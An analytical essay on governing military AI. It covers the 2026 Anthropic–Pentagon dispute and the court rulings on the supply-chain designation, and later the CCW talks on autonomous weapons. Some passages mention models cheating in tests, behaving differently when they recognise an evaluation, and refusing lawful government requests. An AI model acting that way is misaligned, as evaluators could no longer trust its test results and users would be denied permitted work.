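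### How information can travel

A contract can require a developer to hand over test results and give notice before it replaces a model, and can require the customer to report failures. But negotiators usually write these terms before anyone has used the system for the task in question, so the contract itself can't describe how the system behaves in that task. Both sides also tend to keep the text secret, which prevents other buyers from copying good clauses.

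A usage policy is a developer's list of what customers may not do with its model. Anthropic's policy covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", so it is partly a warning about performance. But a ban comes without evidence, so the customer can't tell whether the model fails at the forbidden task once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand, or whether it does the task well and the company objects on moral grounds. The Pentagon's version of the policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It was only a contractual promise, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

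An armed force learns more from evaluations before deployment than the developer does. Each time the Pentagon considers a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but neither runs nor supervises these tests. This makes the tests more independent, but it also means that Anthropic learns only what the testers choose to pass on. The testers may have to withhold a realistic prompt because it would reveal a military plan. Developers treat their training data and methods as trade secrets, so the testers may not know which weaknesses to look for.

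An engineer with a security clearance who works beside the users can see a failure where it happens and ask what the user was trying to do. According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly provides for such engineers. But because of their clearance, they may be unable to describe a classified failure to the colleagues who would have to correct it. They also work for the seller, which bothered the sailors who, after the Navy's drone boats idled in 2025, complained that company representatives had misguided them.

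Incident reports work best when the failure is obvious. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic heard of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Users are less likely to report a summary that leaves out the source's qualifications, because they may never notice the omission.

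Rare faults are hard to spot without pooled reports. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a unit that uses the system 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would probably take a single case for a fluke. Fifty such units would together see about five cases, perhaps enough for an investigator with all the reports to find what the cases have in common. Secrecy makes reports harder to pool, and so does a supplier's wish to look reliable before the next contract.

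A developer's engineers and an armed force's testers could do joint research before a system enters service, using invented missions that resemble real ones without exposing plans. Such research would face commercial and political obstacles, since a company might reuse what it learns in products for other customers, and officials may not want a supplier to help decide when a weapon is ready. Anthropic offered the Pentagon research of this kind in 2026, during a dispute that was becoming public.

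### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told the company to remove its usage restrictions and allow the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in all the department's contracts for buying AI services. Rosen, who directs Oxford University's technology policy programme, quotes this line from the memorandum: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

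Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had been exchanging emails and draft clauses since December. In a long email of 15 January, Amodei explained the proposed restrictions, which he said came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The information problem calls for this kind of dialogue between states and developers. But in the same emails they were also negotiating over who would control the model, and both sides were arguing about it in public.

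Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no other vendor had raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence.

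Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he objected that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that proper guardrails for such weapons do not yet exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, and that the department had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds and because he thought the law had not caught up with AI.

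The statement gave no failure rate, so outsiders could not check the claim about reliability. The claim is still plausible. Ruling out even a 0.1% failure rate would take thousands of trials without a failure, repeated for each set of conditions and each new model. A general-purpose model also tends to cheat and to behave differently from one run to the next, as researchers have found in civilian tests and simulated crises. Nobody has published evidence that such a model can meet a demanding standard as the sole decision-maker in a weapon.

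On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal determination followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

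### The Pentagon's objection to limits set by a supplier

Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of arrogance, betrayal and "corporate virtue-signaling". The department also had a separate argument, that elected leaders and their appointees answer for military operations, that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and that a supplier that adds its own prohibitions gains a say in operations without answering to voters.

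SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which Michael gave practical examples. One was a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. Another was a laser that automatically shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that the department could not foresee every use it would need over the next 20 years. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account of the talks.

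If the description of the telephone call is accurate, the objection is sound. Nobody should have to ring a supplier while a missile is in the air, and exceptions agreed one at a time will always lag behind events. Michael's examples are also among the easier cases for autonomy. The laser resembles the supervised defences that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. But a clause permitting all lawful uses also covers a drone that hunts for people in a city, which raises far harder questions.

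The two sides disagreed about who should decide when Claude was ready, but hardly about whether it was ready yet. Hegseth called the company's worries understandable, and Michael spoke of autonomy becoming real "someday". An agreed test could have narrowed the disagreement over who decides, for instance by listing the weapons, conditions and failure rates at which the ban would lapse. Amodei's research offer might have led to such a test. The test would not have settled the surveillance dispute, and the department might still have refused to let a supplier help judge readiness.

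The department could also have cancelled the contract or invited new bids, as Rosen points out, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover. The designation went further by keeping Claude out of other contractors' military work. There was a reason for that too, because if the department distrusted the model, it would not want it inside a product bought from someone else.

### One dispute under two laws

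Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Differences between the statutes, which look similar, determined much of the outcome.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
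| Court | Northern District of California, in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Exclusion remains in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had broken the procurement statute. The whole rationale for the designation was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed model, and a model does not drift by itself after training. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it did not trust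 the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but she blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to operational uncertainty. Thayer wrote on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which had backed the Pentagon in the Washington case. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that the military has to be able to rely on a supplier whose product has become critical to its missions.

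The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026, No. 26-1049) that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform.

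Anthropic argued that Congress had meant the law for hostile actors. The majority read "manipulate" as a neutral word, so the company's motives were irrelevant. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the test became what Anthropic does and not why it does it. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.)

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. Katsas relied on the timeline, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only when the negotiations collapsed. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much of the same history.

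Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited the statute to subversive acts carried out through deception. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

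On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company received less procedural protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations do. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the executive.

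### What the Pentagon could check for itself

The D.C. Circuit majority described a "deeply sobering prospect" in which overly constrained models shut down unexpectedly and important operations fail. According to the evidence in the San Francisco case, nobody at Anthropic could have shut down a deployed Claude. But a model can still refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. A contract clause doesn't prevent this because signing it doesn't change the model, so a company that accepts "any lawful use" may still deliver a model that declines to help with a lawful strike.

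Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's answer on shutdowns, which was that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The department tests each version before approving it, so it can find unwelcome refusals, but it could miss one that occurs once in several thousand requests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as peralice's small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggested. The worry about new versions is therefore technically sound, but it applies just as much to GPT, Gemini and Grok.

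At the hearing in May, Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Unpredictability thus served as an argument both for excluding the supplier and for restricting the use. The restriction addresses the danger more directly, because replacing Claude with another unpredictable model leaves the weapon just as unpredictable.

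One episode could discourage other companies from asking questions. Media reports in the court file state that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor as evidence that the company might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use. The evidence before Lin did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the task, the ethics of the operation or something else.

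The Pentagon had some reason to be alarmed by such questions during an operation. But a developer that cannot see classified use can learn about it only by asking, and the integrator is the obvious company to ask. If a question may later be taken as hostility, a cautious executive will ask fewer of them. A channel reserved for technical questions, with agreed contacts on both sides, would let a developer ask, without appearing to seek a veto, whether a model is doing something it was never tested for.

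### The terms other companies accepted

Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to the Pentagon's terms, although some still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work. According to Rosen, OpenAI accepted use for "any lawful purposes" and negotiated safeguards. These reportedly restrict mass domestic surveillance, prohibit the model from directing fully autonomous weapons, confine it to the cloud and place engineers inside the Pentagon. OpenAI had not published the contract when Rosen wrote. In SecurityWeek's account, Michael gave no details of any safeguards for Google or xAI.

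OpenAI's reported bans look similar to the two that Anthropic refused to give up, but how much they add depends on wording that the public has not seen. If they only prohibit what the law already forbids, they add no restriction to "any lawful purposes". If they also prohibit some lawful uses, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly what it punished Anthropic for demanding. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he is a competitor and wrote the memo the day Anthropic lost its own business with the Pentagon.

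The restriction to the cloud is easier to verify than a promise about purposes. A model that runs only in a data centre cannot run on board a drone and choose targets while the enemy jams the drone's radio link. It could still select targets and send them to drones, so the restriction rules out one design for an autonomous weapon but not others.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. But their employers' contracts show that one supplier's refusal can achieve little when the customer has alternatives. In February, Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised these concerns.

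### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

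These deadlines apply to how the companies run themselves and don't limit what an armed force does with a model, so they affect military use indirectly at most. An auditor could ask how a developer tests a model before delivering it to the Pentagon, whether it discloses the faults it finds, and what it does with reports from military customers. But an auditor hired by the company would normally see no more than the company does, and Anthropic could not see prompts or risk scores from Claude Gov. An auditor would need the government's permission to check classified use.

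Anthropic takes part in the accord while the Pentagon excludes its models as a security risk. Other parts of the government also kept working with the company after the designation. According to news reports in the San Francisco case, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

### Talks that cross borders and include companies

Allied forces can lose access to a model because of a dispute they have no part in. Rosen notes that Anthropic's models reach Britain's Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir. The American designation left allies unsure whether they could keep using Claude on shared platforms, how soon the US government might require its removal, and who would pay for that. If Claude were removed, their operators would also have to get used to a new model, so allies have a practical interest in hearing about such disputes early.

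Several proposals would bring companies into wider talks. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help lead arms control. The REAIM summits offer a venue outside the United Nations, although many states in the consultations Afina summarised preferred to deliberate within the UN.

It is harder to say how much a company could disclose in a room that includes its customers' rivals. It could describe general kinds of failure, but not the conditions in which an American weapon fails. Much of the general information is already public, such as how often agents cheat in civilian tests or how an AI crisis adviser's answers vary between runs. The UN research institute's scenarios for autonomous weapons would give the discussion some structure. For each scenario, developers could explain what they would test and which results would worry them, and officers could point out what the tests leave out,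 all without exposing a fielded system.

Companies would also have interests to protect. A large developer may favour reporting duties that small competitors cannot afford, and any supplier may prefer rules that place responsibility on the user. It also matters which companies take part, because makers of general-purpose models know little about the recognition software on a cheap drone, and talks that include only them would not cover many of the weapons now killing people.

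Rosen writes that Chinese state-affiliated commentary has presented the Anthropic dispute as evidence that China's fusion of military and civilian industry works better. This fusion may well produce fewer public quarrels, but it may not produce better information, since a company that cannot refuse its government may also hesitate to report that its product is unready.

### Whether contracts can do the work of public rules

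Rosen argues that contracts cannot substitute for public governance of military AI, and the dispute is good evidence for this. The Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025 and demanded their removal within months. When the company refused, the department turned to competitors. Negotiators settled OpenAI's safeguards quickly, in private and without oversight from Congress. Neither company's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, who had no part in the negotiations. A private contract protects outsiders only if one of the parties chooses to protect them, and the parties can agree to change it.

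The Pentagon's argument also supports legislation. If the military should be free to do anything lawful, the content of the law matters a great deal, and a government that objects to companies setting the limits has good reason to want legislators to set them. A public rule would bind both the department and every supplier. It would also have avoided much of the dispute, since Anthropic could not have been accused of seizing a veto over something Congress had already prohibited or allowed.

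Public rules also have weaknesses. Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it much more easily than Congress can change a statute. Statutes last longer but take years to pass. A legislature also can't know that a particular version of a model drops the word "unconfirmed" when it shortens a report, whereas a contract can require the developer to warn the integrator within days. Where the law sets no limit, a supplier's refusal may be the only one, even if a competitor soon makes it ineffective.

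A statute could therefore define permissible uses, require suppliers and armed forces to report serious faults to each other, and protect companies that raise concerns in good faith, while contracts could cover versions, test conditions and deadlines for notice. The protection for good-faith warnings may matter most after the D.C. Circuit's decision, because the government can now use a supplier's openness about the limits it trains into a model to help make a case for excluding that supplier. Under this arrangement, the company would still have no vote on operations, as the Pentagon wanted.

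## Proposed treaty rules on autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be predicted

Unlike a national statute, which binds one government and its suppliers, a treaty could hold rival states to the same limits. Governments have discussed such limits for autonomous weapons since 2013, when the parties to the CCW agreed to hold a first informal meeting of experts the following year. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties created the GGE at their 2016 review conference. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, and in 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that, in September 2025, 42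 states were ready to negotiate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 by August 2026, 66 of them parties to the CCW. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the GGE adopted its elements by consensus.

To reach consensus, the group dropped the rule most directly relevant to unexpected behaviour. The July 2026 draft, discussed in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would have banned the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Brazil and the ICRC told a preparatory meeting on 8 September that the adopted text no longer contained this ban, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group also dropped several other provisions in the last two days.

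| Provision | Draft of 3 September | Adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use when the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Kept | Dropped |
| Systems to be reliable, predictable and traceable | Kept, with "adequately" before "reliable" | Dropped |
| Systems to be explainable | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ban on making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring unlawful LAWS | Dropped | Dropped |
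| Legal review after a modification | Kept | Dropped |
| Human approval of material changes to mission or targets | Kept | Dropped |
| Control and human judgement to comply with the law | Kept | Kept |
| No transfer of accountability to machines | Kept | Kept |

Delegates had reason to expect that some provisionally agreed wording would be dropped late in the negotiations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which set out that wording, began with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

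### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and fatally attack a target without its operator intervening.

A few hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding of this paragraph (United Nations transcript, 4 September). The paragraph covers what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, which closes a loophole. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone says an operator fully performs its missions, but under this reading an autonomous mode that can kill would be enough to bring the drone within the text.

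A weapon is covered if the people planning the attack give it a class of targets, such as "tanks", and it finds the targets itself, but not if they have already picked a specific group of targets, such as an identified formation. This distinction is less useful once an identified formation has scattered, as in Just Security's example of the drone swarm.

Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. In den Bosch said the new phrase meant the same, but the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). For example, a weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The old wording clearly excluded the station from the weapon, but the new wording might include it. In a network of sensors and launchers, which components count as the weapon could change from one attack to the next, and states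 might have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

That would be inconvenient for military lawyers, but the broad reading would cover the interface between different firms' software. If the account given to Reuters is right, the US Navy's drone-boat collision arose partly at such an interface, which a definition limited to the boat would not have covered.

### How the ban dropped out

Existing law already prohibits part of what the ban would have covered. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks by means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. The draft rule added a duty to anticipate effects and explicitly mentioned LAWS. Researchers from Utrecht University argued on 2 September that states already have this duty implicitly, because nobody can weigh civilian harm or take precautions without foreseeing what an attack will do (United Nations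 transcript).

The transcripts of the GGE's last week, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), record resistance to this ban. On the afternoon of 3 September, Russia asked to replace "prohibited in all circumstances" with "must not be used", both here and in the more general bans beside it. Russia called the change stylistic, and India was sympathetic. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru objected. They want a "two-tier" treaty that bans some LAWS and regulates the rest, and they wanted the wording to make clear which rules were bans. The United States said it had long had technical concerns about this ban, which it thought overlapped with the general ones.

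In den Bosch set the paragraph aside for later. The final negotiations were private, so it is not publicly known which states insisted on the deletion. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The general ban on LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use seems to have survived. It probably still uses Russia's verb, "must", because Turkey listed that paragraph on the last evening among those that use the word.

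### One loitering weapon under the ban

Suppose an armed force has a loitering munition that searches for mobile missile launchers and dives on the first vehicle it classifies as one. It carries a single warhead, searches 30 square kilometres and shuts down after an hour. In clear-weather trials, it mistook one civilian lorry in a thousand for a launcher.

A commander wants to send an autonomous weapon that attacks launchers over farmland that most civilians have left, where about 20 lorries pass in an hour. The chance that it mistakes any of them for a launcher is about 2%. The commander can anticipate the possible effects, and the boundary, the timer and the single warhead limit them. The draft ban would probably permit this use, but the attack would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions.

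Over a motorway with 2,000 lorries an hour, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 86%. Unless the munition finds a real launcher first, it will probably destroy a civilian lorry. A rule that required only predictability would allow the munition to be used there, because this outcome is easy to anticipate, but the draft ban would prohibit it because the commander cannot confine the effects to military vehicles.

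If the munition is used in heavy snow, and nobody has tested it in those conditions, it may misidentify one lorry in a thousand or one in five, and the commander has no basis for predicting which. The ban would apply even if the munition would have performed perfectly, because it concerns what the user can know before launch. The ban would also apply on farmland in clear weather if the supplier had just replaced the recognition software and nobody had repeated the trials.

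The motorway attack remains unlawful without the new ban, because existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ban's absence matters more for the attack in the snow, where a government could argue that the law requires only feasible precautions, that no army can test in all weathers and that its commander made a reasonable guess. The draft ban would have made that argument much harder to defend. But it set no numerical limit on how uncertain a forecast may be, so two governments could still have disagreed about the 2% risk over the farmland.

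### Control and human judgement

For years the GGE used the phrase "human judgement and control", but the adopted text has "control and human judgement". Israel explained on 1 September that the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates, whereas people may also exercise judgement when they design it, plan the mission and switch it on (United Nations transcript). Greece and Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

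Ireland suggested that users should keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. That is a good objection for air defence, but it is weak when applied to a munition that spends an hour looking for launchers.

The ICRC's position avoids this difficulty because it holds that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon. A timer can limit those effects where an operator cannot. Direct control also does not guarantee control over the effects, as when the Patriot crew fired on the British Tornado.

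The drafts listed ways of exercising control, including limits on types of target, duration, area and scale. The ICRC regarded these as a minimum and pointed out that the list gave no numerical limits. Canada replied that the measures were not existing obligations and that states did not have to adopt all of them. When the words "as feasible" appeared in a neighbouring paragraph on 3 September, Sri Lanka objected that they could turn a legal duty into an operational preference.

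Norway said the adopted version lists only some of the relevant measures. It omits the earlier requirement that a person approve material changes to the mission or the targets, which would have stopped a loitering munition from widening its own search when it found nothing. Turkey had said that such a rule should still let a weapon act within limits a person had already approved, which seems reasonable and would have preserved most of the rule's value.

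### Four adjectives and a qualifier

The July draft required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Engineers can measure these properties in the ways described earlier, but diplomats had trouble deciding what the words would mean in law.

The United Kingdom said on 2 September that "predictable", "traceable" and "explainable" have no distinct legal meaning. It added that "traceable" refers to reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, not to finding the responsible commander. Because the paragraph's first sentence already covered predictability and reliability, the United Kingdom suggested that the second refer only to explainability. In den Bosch's draft the next morning instead dropped "explainable" and kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". Chile, Pakistan and Stop Killer Robots regretted the removal of "explainable".

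France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted the qualifier "adequately" or "sufficiently". The chair put "adequately" before "reliable", but Turkey wanted a qualifier for "predictable" as well, arguing that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learning system or a human operator. Pakistan, which strongly defended the criteria, agreed that absolute predictability was unattainable and was open to any qualifier, so the paragraph probably did not fail because of disagreement over the qualifier.

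The rule needs a qualifier such as "adequately" because no weapon is perfectly reliable, but a lecturer from the University of Nottingham asked what standard the word sets. A treaty could let each state choose an acceptable failure rate for a stated use, but require the state to write it down before testing begins. That would at least prevent a government from looking at the test results and then deciding that they were adequate.

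The United States and Israel objected more strongly and preferred to delete the paragraph. Israel said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to IHL. The United States was willing to work on the terms but thought they needed much more time. Switzerland replied by asking how anyone could estimate collateral damage from a system whose effects they could not predict.

Utrecht University had suggested resolving this by covering the substance of the four words elsewhere in the text. The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate already covered predictability, the provisions on testing and bias covered reliability, and the requirement that people can understand the system covered explainability. For traceability, the researchers proposed a duty to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let a state review how a weapon had functioned. This was sensible advice,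 but it assumed that the ban would stay in the text.

According to in den Bosch, the remaining requirement is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. This is a step in the right direction, but taken literally, a commander could meet the requirement by understanding that a weapon is erratic.

### Testing, modification and accountability

The adopted text includes measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, but France lists the technical details of testing among the unfinished subjects. These details can affect how thorough the testing is. An earlier version called for testing in "variable" environments. After that word was removed, the Utrecht researchers warned that a state could test in a narrow range of conditions that did not reflect real use.

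The draft also required a new legal review when a modification materially affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Ukraine called this requirement an important safeguard, Russia considered it redundant, and the United States said it could not accept it. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, objected to review language borrowed from that treaty. The adopted elements still include reviews of new weapons, and Turkey understands that each state conducts them according to its own obligations.

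The United States refused even though its own Directive 3000.09 already requires a new review after substantial changes. It was presumably worried about its own practice becoming an international duty in somebody else's wording. It later said the group had run out of time on the review of modifications, so this gap may be among the easier ones to fill.

The group agreed that people cannot transfer accountability to machines, but had trouble with the wording. Russia wanted "responsibility" and "accountability" to appear together throughout, and the United States wondered whether "accountability" meant the same as "responsibility" or referred to punishing those who break the rules. The difference matters when a weapon behaves unexpectedly, because the commander who launched it may have broken no rule. The agreed principle does not settle whether the commander, the tester or the developer should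 answer for the result.

### Making and selling weapons that nobody may use

Until 3 September, a further paragraph barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they could not use lawfully. That morning, In den Bosch explained that it was removed because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while the weaker "should" might have diluted states' existing obligations (United Nations transcript).

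Some states also had doubts about the paragraph's substance. Australia said a future treaty would need exceptions for countermeasures, presumably because a state may have to build a dangerous weapon to learn how to defend against it. Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction. Germany said it deeply regretted the deletion and still considered these issues part of any future negotiation. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and New Zealand also regretted it.

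A rule that covers only use takes effect late. By the time a commander has to decide whether an attack is lawful, a factory may have built thousands of the weapons, soldiers will have trained with them, and the commander may have no other weapon available. Such a rule also leaves exporters free to sell the weapons to less scrupulous governments. India proposed a duty to prevent diversion, theft and illicit acquisition, which would address weapons reaching armed groups illegally but not sales that governments approve.

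### The ICRC's two further demands

The ICRC considered even the July draft incomplete, because it mostly restated existing law. The ICRC wants a ban on developing or using LAWS that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It also wants to restrict all other LAWS to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons that target people partly because people are hard to classify. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but may look much the same to a sensor as one taking cover. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. It also expects them to spread to police forces and armed groups.

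The military objection is that infantry do much of the fighting, so a weapon that finds soldiers by itself would be valuable in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots. In a trench system without civilians, the risk falls mainly on soldiers trying to surrender. Artillery also endangers these soldiers, but its crew can stop firing when an observer sees a white flag, while a drone beyond radio contact will continue its attack.

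The proposed rule would also allow a weapon to destroy a tank with four people inside but not to attack one sentry. This makes more sense as a way to prevent errors than as a way to save soldiers' lives, because a tank is easier to recognise than a sentry and cannot be mistaken for a farmer.

The second demand concerns objects whose status changes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to ordinary service before the strike. Earlier drafts, including the December 2025 draft, contained the restriction. It would have ruled out the Russian strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia whether or not soldiers had been refuelling there.

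An opponent could exploit such a rule by moving troops in civilian lorries, which would be safe from autonomous weapons, though not from weapons that a person aims. Defence against small drones is a bigger problem, because a hobby quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably a military objective only through its use, and it may look the same as a photographer's. Negotiators might need an exception for objects that are about to hit a defended position.

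The restriction would also not prevent some serious mistakes, such as the Patriot shootdowns of two allied aircraft in 2003, because both aircraft were military by nature. Still, most autonomous weapons now in service already target only objectives that are military by nature, so states could accept this limit more easily than a ban on targeting people.

Russia rejects any additional restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for them and that LAWS could significantly reduce harm. That may be true of some weapons, but Russia gave no figures. A weapon that is more accurate than a soldier would also easily meet a requirement that its users can anticipate its effects.

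### The Review Conference of November 2026

After the GGE finished, the main dispute was whether to negotiate or keep discussing. Brazil, coordinating with Norway and Ireland, had already called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria had done so for the African parties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted text as a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress made. Panama said five days of meetings a year would be enough if there were no negotiations.

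The European states took different positions. Austria, Ireland and Norway wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Switzerland also wanted binding rules but was open to combining them with political commitments. France could support negotiations but was ready to accept less for the sake of consensus. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without saying it should be binding, and the United Kingdom asked only for a new mandate that could win broad support.

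Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. China favoured developing rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to all, but left open how far it would go. The United States asked for several years of work, more meetings and expert subgroups, with an emphasis on how existing law applies. It also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. India wanted deliberations to continue, and Turkey said the work should not lead to a binding treaty.

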